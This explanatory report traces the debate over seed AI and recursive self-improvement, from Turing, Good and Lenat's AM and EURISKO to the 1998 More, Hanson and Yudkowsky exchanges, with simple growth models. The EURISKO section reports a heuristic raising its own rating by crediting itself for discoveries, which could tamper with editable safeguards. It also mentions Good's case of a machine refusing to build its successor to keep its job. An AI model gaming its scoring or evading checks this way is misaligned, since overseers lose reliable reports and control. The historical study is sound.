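# Where the hard work of building superhuman AI lies: in designing the first self-improving system, or in everything after it

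## What the question asks

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence clearly more capable than any human. In the late 1990s, when writers often called it "transhuman AI", some expected that programmers would only need to design one system that could improve its own design, and that superhuman AI would quickly follow. Others replied that even if someone could build such a system, most of the engineering and theory would still be left to do.

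The hope behind the indirect route goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The dispute over where the work lies took shape in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate about the novelist Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence. During that debate Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished design document with the joking alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (a Power is a superhuman mind). Yudkowsky said the philosopher Max More had prompted the document by challenging the assertion that human-level AI implies transhuman AI. The title leaves unclear whether the hard steps come before or after the first system begins to improve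 itself, which is the question in dispute.

Suppose a team of a hundred people sets out to build superhuman AI, and after ten years finishes a program that can find and carry out improvements to its own design. The program is worse than its makers at almost everything, but each improvement makes it a little better at finding the next. How much of the total work has the team done?

On one view, a team that has built the first self-improving system has done nearly all the work that needs human ingenuity, because the system can learn and redesign itself and the team mostly has to let it run. On the other view, the team has done rather little. The system still lacks almost everything a capable mind knows. It will also meet design problems that its makers never thought about, and somebody or something has to solve each of them.

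### Seeds, architecture and content

The program in this example is a seed AI, a term Yudkowsky invented. *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky, 1999), defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the general design of how it represents things, learns and searches. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology. According to the message, the whole point is to reach transhuman intelligence. A self-tuning program that never gets far past its starting level would therefore be a failed seed AI.

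Part of the question is how capable the seed, the first self-improving system, must be at the start. The entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site, supposes that it would probably begin with minimal intelligence and that success would depend on creating adequate starting conditions. Choosing those conditions might take anywhere from an afternoon to half a century.

The usual contrast is with a hand-coded system, which programmers write line by line or fact by fact. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge for a computer. It predicts that both projects like Cyc and neural networks, which most AI now uses, will have a harder time improving themselves than a system designed to do so. A system can therefore fit the original picture of a seed poorly without being hand-coded.

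The contrast rests on a division between a system's architecture and its content, meaning the knowledge and particular skills it holds. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrated the division with an example from biology. Human genes store a limited amount of complexity that wires up the hippocampus, a part of the brain that serves memory, and the hippocampus then encodes a lifetime of memories. "Cognitive content is open-ended", Yudkowsky wrote, while architecture is bounded. If that holds for machines, a team can finish the architecture and let the content accumulate, whereas a team that types in content has no natural stopping place.

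The example shows only that a designer need not supply everything a mind will come to know. It does not show that a bounded design is small, or that a single design will work all the way from a weak seed to a superhuman mind. Content that nobody types in still takes work, because learning uses data, computing power and time.

### What makes improvement recursive

Many programs improve with use, but most are not seed AIs. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, separates three cases. Some software modifies itself without getting better, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. Some improves itself at a task, usually with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Recursively self-improving software must also get better at improving itself.

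Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites source code to run faster. Someone applies it to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3% (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more the gain falls to zero. Each round uses the product of the last, so the loop looks recursive from the outside, even though the improvement stops. Buying more memory also fails the test, because it helps almost any program without making the program better at finding improvements. A system that invented a faster kind of memory would come closer.

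Usage has since become much looser. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the move from general to superhuman AI, applies the term to any process in which AI helps its own research and development and the improved AI then helps further. The term has also become more common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counted 173 papers on the preprint server arXiv with some form of it in the title or abstract by 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 dated from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that the field's many "self-" words, such as self-refine, self-play and self-evolve, hide enormous differences in ambition. This report uses the term in its stricter sense, a loop in which a system's improvements also make it better at finding the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026)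 traces that sense to Yudkowsky's early writing on seed AI.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Where does the hard work lie?" runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them settles very little about the others.

*How much design work must come before the seed?* Yudkowsky's 2001 book lists two sets of assumptions, one cautious for a forecaster and the other cautious for a safety engineer. On the forecaster's list, a system needs nearly human intelligence before its self-improvement can take off, which puts most of the climb to human level before the seed. On the engineer's list, a self-modifying system can begin an open-ended build-up of complexity with no general intelligence at all, so most of the climb comes after the seed. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was the most likely outcome as well as the one to prepare for, but the lists are not evidence for either assumption.

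*How quickly do later steps get harder?* An observer can infer almost nothing about this from how long it took to design the seed, the first self-improving system. One team might spend thirty years designing a seed and then find that every later improvement is about as easy as the last, while another might stumble on a seed in a year and then see its progress slow because the easy improvements came first.

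*Who does the later work?* In the original picture, the machine does it alone. Yampolskiy also describes a mixed arrangement in which human scientists use steadily better software to write better AI. He calls this indirect recursive improvement because the scientists themselves do not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automatic tests and computing equipment, with no single AI rewriting itself. It also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that the loop is sustained. A laboratory could give most of its programming to AI and still depend on a few people to decide what is worth trying.

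Someone who says that "most of the work comes later" might mean that the seed is easy to design, that the later steps are hard, or that people will still have to do those steps. Critics of the seed idea have tended to mean the last two.

### A great deal of work need not take long

The easiest mistake in this dispute is to confuse work with time. The imagined team of a hundred people has worked for ten years, or 1,000 person-years. If getting from its seed to superhuman AI takes another 10,000 person-years of research, the critic is right about the work, because the team has done only about 9% of it.

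Now suppose that the program, running on the computers available, does as much research in a year as 10,000 people. The remaining work then takes one year, so building the seed was 9% of the work but took 91% of the time. If the program instead only makes the hundred researchers 25% more productive, the remaining work takes eighty years.

The amount of work doesn't determine whether it takes one year or eighty. The reasons to expect something nearer to one year are familiar advantages of software, several of which Yampolskiy lists. For example, software needs no sleep, and its owners can copy it instantly. But a project with little work left can still take a long time to finish, because an experiment that takes a year to produce a result may need only a few hours of anyone's attention.

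### A model with two numbers

The example above treats the remaining work as a single task and the program's speed as fixed. In a seed AI, both change as the work proceeds. Two numbers are enough for a first description of these changes.

Suppose each improvement makes research *g* times faster, and the next one needs *h* times as much work. The time an improvement takes is its work divided by the speed of research, so each one takes *h/g* times as long as the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, the *n*th one after it takes (*h/g*)ⁿ units.

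If *g* = 1.25, each improvement speeds up research by a quarter. The steps then get shorter if *h* = 1.1, since the ratio is 1.1/1.25 = 0.88, and longer if *h* = 1.4, since the ratio is 1.12.

| First step = 1 | *h* = 1.1 | *h* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the tenth further step | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| Speed of research during that step | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Time for that step | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Work in all eleven steps | 18.5 | 98.7 |
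| Time for all eleven steps | 6.3 | 20.7 |

With *h* = 1.1, the tenth further step takes about 28% as long as the first, although it needs 2.6 times the work. Each step takes 0.88 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of steps would finish in 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, times the first step's time. The total work would have no limit, since every step needs more than the last, so the gap between the two claims is as wide as it can get.

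With *h* = 1.4, the tenth further step takes about 3.1 times as long as the first. The system is improving recursively, and research during that step runs more than nine times as fast as it did at the start, but its problems get harder faster than its research speeds up. The second column is therefore a counterexample to the Alignment Forum page's claim that once a system can improve its own ability to improve, each step will yield exponentially more than the last. Recursive improvement alone doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up; that depends on how *g* compares with *h*.

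Economists usually express the same comparison as a single number, the returns to research, *r* = log *g* / log *h*. It is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, and progress accelerates when it is above 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe *r* as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and guess that it is around 1 for AI software. They illustrate acceleration with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only about 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

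The model excludes the time it took to design the seed, because it starts counting once the seed exists. The arithmetic is the same whether people or machines do the research, as long as each improvement speeds up the research by the same factor. The model also leaves out several things that could change the result.

One is fixed delay. Suppose the first step takes twelve months, and two of those are a training run that greater intelligence can't shorten. With *h* = 1.1, the other ten months shrink as before, and the tenth further step takes about 4.8 months instead of 3.3. Because no step can take less than two months, the endless series no longer finishes in a finite time.

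The model also leaves out hardware. It lets research speed up by the same factor every time, as if research needed only ideas. AI research also needs computing power to test those ideas, and researchers who think ten times as fast on the same machines may spend most of their time waiting for results. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition already had the redesign stopping at the limits of available hardware, but it doesn't specify how soon the redesign would reach them.

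Finally, *g* and *h* will not stay constant. In the first case they cannot, because research would become infinitely fast after 8.3 units of time, and Davidson and colleagues accept that any such acceleration must eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program shows one way this can happen: its gains shrink until *g* is 1 and the loop produces no further improvement. A new idea could instead make the next several steps easier than the last. Small changes matter. With *g* still at 1.25, each step takes 4% less time than the one before if *h* is 1.2, and 4% more if *h* is 1.3.

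## 1950 to 1997: a machine to be taught, and a machine to be filled with facts

The idea of starting with a small design and letting it acquire the rest is much older than the term "seed AI". The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to avoid a programming job that looked far too long.

### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is best known for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Near the end, Turing guessed that a machine would need at most a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

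The figures agree. Sixty workers each typing 1,000 digits a day for 50 years, with no days off, would produce 1.095 billion digits in 3,000 person-years of typing.

As a quicker method, Turing suggested writing something like a child's mind and then teaching it. An adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. A programmer who writes an adult mind directly has to supply the results of all three. Turing hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that the mechanism would be easy to program.

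Turing estimated that, as a first approximation, teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If that means one adult working full time for twenty years, it is 20 person-years, less than 1% of the work of writing the adult program by hand. But Turing also expected the early designs to be poor, so an experimenter would have to build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. If every trial needed a full upbringing, 150 of them would take as much work as writing the adult program directly. Turing hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

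In Turing's scheme, people improve the machine's design, and the machine fills the notebook by learning. The machine could work out some of its own rules of reasoning, such as which method to try first, but the underlying rules stayed fixed. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The child machine therefore falls short of a seed AI, which redesigns itself. Turing also had little evidence that the scheme would work. He had taught one simple machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he considered the teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. No one seriously tried the proposal until decades later, when machines learned from data at scale.

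Turing also compared minds to nuclear piles. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in return. In a few minds, a single idea leads to a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made to do the same and had no answer, but the comparison fits what happened when people tried to build programs that made discoveries.

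### Good's argument, and where it starts

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the 1965 paper that introduced the "intelligence explosion", makes its case in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
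4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People need never make another invention, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument's key step is to infer that a machine better at all intellectual work is also better at machine design. This is valid, but only because the definition covers "all" intellectual work. The argument doesn't show that a program worse than its makers at nearly everything, like the seed imagined in the previous section, would be better than them at designing machines.

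The definition implies only one better machine. An explosion, in which better machines keep arriving faster and faster, also requires that the difficulty of each new design rise no more than the designers' ability does. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but gave no argument that this condition would hold. He did consider a machine that refuses to build its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

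Good's argument does not cover the work of building the ultraintelligent machine, but he had views on that too. He thought the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, and that people would teach it much as they teach a child, provided they had chosen the network's parameters correctly. Finding the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, would take speculation, theory and experiment. This is close to Turing's plan, which also began with an unknown amount of trial and error.

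Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed at the relative costs. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a "small percentage" more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The 1965 paper gave a higher relative cost for the last step. Good thought it fairly probable that, if someone could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent.

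The 1962 guess puts nearly all of the cost before human level, and the 1965 guess puts half of it there. Neither guess was based on measurement, and Good gave 1978 as the date for the whole development. By then a program had at least attempted to advance from near the lowest level of ability in one narrow field.

### AM: rules that propose concepts

Douglas Lenat wrote the program, AM, as a doctoral project at Stanford University. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, set out to automate the judgment of which ideas are worth defining and which patterns are worth a conjecture, a part of mathematics that textbooks leave out, but the program did not prove anything.

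Lenat gave AM 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as deletion and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about 25 slots for things like examples, definitions, generalisations and an estimate of its worth, and most of the slots were blank. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with the reasons for doing it and a priority based on those reasons. It repeatedly took the highest-priority task and ran the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a slot, define a new concept with blank slots of its own, or add tasks to the list.

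AM's discovery of numbers shows how this worked. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to weaken a test that nearly everything fails, so AM weakened "is equal to" until it had "has the same length as", which is the beginning of counting. AM found prime numbers using two other heuristics. One was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication gave AM the divisors of a number. The other was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes.

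AM arrived at multiplication in four separate ways. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742). But it never came close to fractions, and it dropped exponentiation after finding no interesting properties of it. Its performance got steadily worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, because the heuristics that had worked well for sets were little help with numbers, and AM could not produce good new ones. As in Turing's small pile, each new idea led to fewer ideas worth having. AM's best ideas were fully developed only when Lenat worked on them by hand.

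### EURISKO: rules that modify rules

If AM stopped because it lacked new heuristics, a natural remedy was to have it explore heuristics too. Lenat began work on this in 1976 with a successor called EURISKO. The work took about six years, and the early results were terrible.

In the 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explained why. AM had represented each mathematical concept as a few lines of LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to such a program often gives another sensible concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. AM had been exploring short LISP programs, and much of its success came from how many of them were meaningful. But the heuristics had "if" and "then" parts, some over a page long, and small changes to those nearly always produced rubbish.

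Lenat fixed this by breaking every heuristic into dozens of small slots, each for one kind of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, and changes began to produce useful rules again. Heuristics now had the same format as everything else in the program, so the same procedures could work on them.

In one episode, a heuristic that Lenat labelled H12 had succeeded many times. Another rule was to generalise whatever succeeded often, so EURISKO set out to generalise H12. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, and EURISKO produced a version that applied when any one of them held. EURISKO considered the new version much more often than the original, but it was relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and tracked how they performed. It permanently kept a rule against replacing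 "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

This is a small but real case of a program improving the means by which it improves. It also went wrong in ways that an ordinary program cannot. Lenat found that one new heuristic had reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could tamper in the same way with any safeguard whose code they could edit, so Lenat made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

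EURISKO's best-known success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron contest of the game *Traveller*, where each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the rules, which filled well over a hundred pages, and supplied a conventional fleet of about twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, identified why the winner had won, and used the results to write design rules for the next variations. After many hundreds of hours, it had a fleet of 96 mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles.

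The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire cost EURISKO fifteen ships and its opponent five, which favoured EURISKO because it had started with 96 ships and its opponent with 20. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. It reached that design quickly, partly because some of what it had learned still held, including a rule that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

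Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit made no difference. Lenat also reviewed the results every twelve hours or so of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

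Elsewhere the results were mixed. EURISKO found a compact new component for three-dimensional computer chips. In mathematics it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to mathematics. Lenat thought such programs do best where few people have looked and where the computer can run the experiments itself. A program that proposed genetics experiments would have to wait for a person to carry them out.

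The most telling result for the seed AI idea came from EURISKO's changes to its own code. It could replace a slow equality test with a faster one, which occasionally helped but often introduced a bug. Lenat had also written the control loop, which chose the tasks and ran the rules, so that EURISKO could modify it, but every attempt produced bugs.

### Three diagnoses, and Cyc

EURISKO stopped improving once Lenat stopped tending it. In *Discovery Systems*, a paper on a successor program at MIT, Haase (1987) observed that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

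Lenat's explanation changed. In 1976, Lenat's explanation was that AM lacked heuristics. In 1983, Lenat mainly blamed representation, ranking a suitable way of writing knowledge down as even more necessary than discovering new heuristics. Lenat also wrote *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* with the computer scientist John Seely Brown. In an extract in *Doug Lenat* (2023), a web page about Lenat's work, they call acquiring knowledge the "chief bottleneck" in building large AI programs and the search for a good representation "just as serious".

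Nobody tested these explanations properly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM "a methodological failure of AI" for that reason, despite its interesting behaviour. Lenat had done some experiments and found, for instance, that AM never reached numbers if it started without the concept of equality. But the heuristics were so entangled in AM's code that Lenat could not easily measure what each one contributed.

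The explanation Lenat eventually acted on was a shortage of knowledge, and the 1983 papers show signs of it. Lenat blamed the failed edits to the control loop partly on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming", which is a lack of knowledge. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), he noted that people looking for patterns can draw on a rich store of facts and images, which programs lack. He came to believe that learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, so a program that knows very little can learn very little, however clever its methods.

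In 1984 Lenat therefore started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its staff wrote down common sense in a formal language, one assertion at a time, such as "a mother is older than her child" or "water runs downhill". This was the typing job that Turing had hoped to avoid, but Lenat meant it to be temporary. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was to learn mostly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck, and later to make discoveries.

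The usual figures for the plan, from 1986, are 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, or about three rules per person per working day. By the late 2010s the usual figures were some 25 million assertions and more than 1,000 person-years. Rules and assertions are not quite the same unit, but the project had clearly used about three times the planned effort and written down far more than planned. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it did not reach the point where reading could replace hand entry, and it showed no sign of the general intelligence its builders had hoped for.

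### Two lessons from one program

People have drawn opposite conclusions from EURISKO, and both were available by the time Cyc began. One is that EURISKO had the wrong architecture. It worked when Lenat found a format in which small changes made sense, and failed where the format was poor, so a better design might have kept going. This conclusion suits the seed AI proposal because it leaves the main task with the designer of the first system. The other is that EURISKO lacked knowledge. Lenat had to type in 146 concepts before it could play one game, and it understood too little about programming to repair its own control loop. If the problem was a lack of knowledge, a better loop would soon have run out of material too, and most of the work lay in supplying it. The disagreement continued in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which Hanson defended Cyc.

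EURISKO's record does not settle the matter, partly because its improvements support both sides. When it split an overcrowded slot for the parts of a chip into separate slots for gates, wires and channels, it changed its own representation, which is part of its architecture, but it needed its knowledge of chips to do so. Cyc's disappointing outcome is evidence against the idea that typed-in knowledge is enough. It is much weaker evidence about whether EURISKO would have gone further with more knowledge, because Lenat had left discovery for the last stage of his plan for Cyc, after people had typed in knowledge and the system had learned more by reading.

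## 1998 to 2003: the seed AI proposal and the first objections

Yudkowsky blamed EURISKO's failure on its design rather than a shortage of knowledge. He thought the program could not program itself for new domains, and that a system that understood program architecture could. He built a forecast on this diagnosis in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). The essay was a reply to Max More, who had raised what Yudkowsky called the best objection in the debate on Vinge's ideas. Much of the argument that followed took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology.

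### More's doubt

More was sure that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superhuman AI would follow quickly and almost automatically. He granted that speeding up a human-level mind would probably be easy, but Vinge himself had remarked that a very fast-thinking dog still cannot play chess. A sped-up human mind would still have a limited imagination, lose its way in long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for its experiments to finish.

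More also pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves any smarter. He saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI may think much faster than one person, but a community of researchers can make up for that by dividing the work.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky's reply relates three quantities. Power is the raw computing speed available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence is the ability to do interesting things with code, including the program's own code. They form a loop:

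1. Power and efficiency together determine how intelligent the program is.
2. A more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency.
3. Higher efficiency makes the program more intelligent again, on the same computer.

Suppose each unit of added intelligence lets the program find enough efficiency to gain another *k* units. If *k* stays at 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to a total of 2 units and then the process stops. If *k* is 0.9 the total is 10, if it is 0.99 the total is 100, and if it is 1 or more the gains never stop. Yudkowsky called such a halt a bottleneck, and he called the point where each gain leads to another at least as large the "Transcend Point". Near 1, a small change in *k* makes a large difference to the total, which is a fair reason to expect either very little improvement or a great deal. But the illustration assumes that *k*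 stays constant, and the critics doubted that it would.

Hanson found the argument muddled and restated it in symbols. In a reply, Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, accepted the translation with one quibble. Call power *P*, optimisation *O* and intelligence *I*. An AI that spends all its time on one of these improves it at a rate *A*, *B* or *C*, and each rate depends on the current values of all three quantities. An AI that divides its time in the fractions *a*, *b* and *c* gets

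*P′* = *aA*, *O′* = *bB*, *I′* = *cC*,

where the prime means the rate of change. The AI stalls completely when *A*, *B* and *C* are all zero, because it can no longer design better chips, speed up the abilities it has or invent new ones. Yudkowsky assumed that *A* would be zero for most of the climb. Until the AI was far more capable than people, it would depend on human chip designers, who were doubling computing power every eighteen months.

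Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a breakthrough instead of a stall. Yudkowsky answered that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y′* = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". Four simple growth rules show that this is wrong. The table gives the time *y* takes to complete each of its first three doublings.

| Growth rule | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
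|---|---|---|---|
| *y′* = 1/*y* | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| *y′* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *y′* = *y* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| *y′* = *y*² | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under the last rule, *y* becomes infinite after one unit of time. Under the first, *y* keeps growing without jumping, but each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. A self-improving system could follow the first rule if each improvement made the next one harder.

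Yudkowsky based the forecast on more than the equation. Three weeks earlier, he had offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow the equation. When Hanson asked for something stronger than analogies, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Nobody could check this claim, because the design was half written and the program did not exist.

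### A stall, then a snap

The finished half of *Coding a Transhuman AI* covered modules for particular domains, a world-model to connect them, symbols, memory and goals. Yudkowsky said the main gap was symbol formation, the process by which the AI would form new concepts. Once people had filled that gap, he expected the AI to stall because it didn't understand its own architecture. Until it did, it could make its existing parts work better but couldn't write new abilities or a better AI.

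Yudkowsky expected this stall to come before human level, and he expected the AI to need people's help to get past it. For a long period, people would add computers and "fiddle continuously with the code". The AI's intelligence would then suddenly snap upwards, pass human level without stopping, and end high enough to design nanotechnology. The 1998 proposal therefore required a good deal of hard work from people, nearly all of it before the snap. Yudkowsky called the claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck "just a guess".

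Yudkowsky disagreed with More's suspicion that the AI would stop at human level. He argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well past that level, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. If the chess champion Garry Kasparov were joined to Deep Blue, the machine that beat him in 1997, he could wonder where to put a queen and have the results of examining a million moves a fraction of a second later. Programming would benefit even more. People have a visual cortex that helps them see shapes, but no part of the brain built for reading code. An AI could have one, which Yudkowsky called a "codic cortex", and would then be much better than its makers at the work that had produced it.

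That is a good answer if "human-level" means having every human ability. Yudkowsky saw that it could also describe an AI that thinks less well than a person but is fast enough to do as well overall. If such an AI ran on a tenth of the brain's computing power and had no access to more, it might never become more efficient than its makers. Yudkowsky thought it could stay at human level for two or three doublings of computing power, which is three to four and a half years at the usual rate, with an upper limit of ten years.

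In the opposite case, the first seed AI is so crude that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it later becomes as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1% of the machine to match its old intelligence, leaving 99% for growth. A worse first design could therefore lead to a larger jump in intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the amount of hardware might affect the outcome as much as all the complexities of architecture.

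Yudkowsky also made a better argument for More's position than More had. He noted that nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, which might be a bottleneck for any mind, so it is a reasonable guess that AIs will stop there too. He replied that genes, not human intelligence, set up the process that wires human brains. People cannot edit that process, so human history contains no case of a mind redesigning itself. He still conceded twice that More could be right.

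The same answer deals with part of More's point about cognitive scientists, because they cannot rewire their neurons. But they could have written a program more intelligent than themselves if they had had a theory of how to do it. An AI that knew only what they knew would lack that theory too. It could look for the theory faster, but how much that helps depends on how hard the theory is to find.

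### Hanson on small insights and easy gains

Hanson's objection was about how hard each successive improvement would be. He thought many people imagined a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If every 1% is equally hard to get, each step takes slightly less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first step takes one week, this happens after 101 weeks.

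But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step needs 2% more work than the one before, the steps take more time instead of less. The engineer's intelligence doubles after about seventy steps, and by then a step takes two weeks.

Hanson gave several examples of this pattern. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further schooling eventually adds less to a student's productivity. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. For decades computers had made engineers much more capable, yet chips had kept improving at the same pace because the design tasks had also become harder.

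In December 1998 Yudkowsky replied that none of these examples includes feedback into intelligence. Rising IQ scores reflect better brains, but better brains do not improve evolution, the process that designed them. Better chips give engineers better tools but do not improve their brains. When intelligence improves, the mind can see improvements that it could not see before, so it draws up a new list and can again start with the easiest.

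Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else". By his account, Yudkowsky did not count improvements in IQ, knowledge, communication and design aids as feedback, because he thought true intelligence was something else that had not changed in eons. Hanson allowed that such a thing might exist and that learning to improve it might have great effects, but he saw no particular reason to believe in it.

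Yudkowsky's new list could exist, and it would mean that an improvement sometimes makes the next one easier rather than harder. But the argument doesn't establish how good the new list would be. Computers also let engineers consider designs that they could not with slide rules, and chip progress had still not accelerated.

They also disagreed about the size of the insights needed to build AI. Hanson thought that growth came mainly from many small improvements spread across a whole economy, and that people learned the same lesson from writing AI programs. He argued that if half a dozen big insights were enough, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else.

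Yudkowsky answered that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. He then wrote short versions of five big ideas from AI. He described the idea behind neural networks as capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He saw the history of AI as a few successes of this kind among many failures. He compared it to evolution, where long periods of stability end in sudden events such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson replied that the number of Cro-Magnons did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. He said any breakthroughs had changed the growth rate rather than causing a sudden jump in numbers.

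Yudkowsky's reply about relativity works only in part. An important idea can be short and still hard to grasp, but he explained the difficulty by saying that the idea fits into the large structure of science, which is made up of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones. A machine that started with the large ones would still have to learn or rediscover the rest, which is most of what Hanson claimed. They returned to the question in 2008.

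### Brown's formula for progress

Billy Brown, a member of the mailing list, argued in *Challenge of Design Complexity* (1998) that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve. Some proposed forms of nanotechnology would need a decision about every atom, or about 10²² decisions per pound of material, which is far beyond human designers. A self-improving AI would face a further difficulty, because a superintelligent program probably needs computers that only nanotechnology can provide, but designing the nanotechnology probably needs something close to superintelligence. Brown therefore expected the AI to improve in sudden jumps, separated by plateaus while it waited for faster hardware.

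The next day Brown offered a rough formula for the rate of progress:

progress per unit of time = (*R* × *P* × *I*) / (*T* × *C*)

*R* is the resources available to each researcher, *P* is now the number of researchers, and *I* is their average intelligence. *T* is the current level of technology, which is in the denominator because advanced technology is harder to improve. *C* is the time and effort researchers need to communicate with one another.

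If progress means growth in *T*, the formula can produce every row of the earlier table:

- If nothing but *T* changes, the rate of growth is proportional to 1/*T*, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last.
- If *I* rises in proportion to *T*, technology grows at a steady rate.
- If *R* rises in proportion to *T* as well, growth is exponential.
- If *C* also falls in inverse proportion to *T*, the rate is proportional to *T*², and technology would become infinitely advanced in a finite time.

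The result depends on how strongly better technology raises *R* and *I* and lowers *C*. Brown did not estimate these effects, so his formula is no evidence for a slow rise. He thought enhancing intelligence would increase both the rate of progress and its acceleration.

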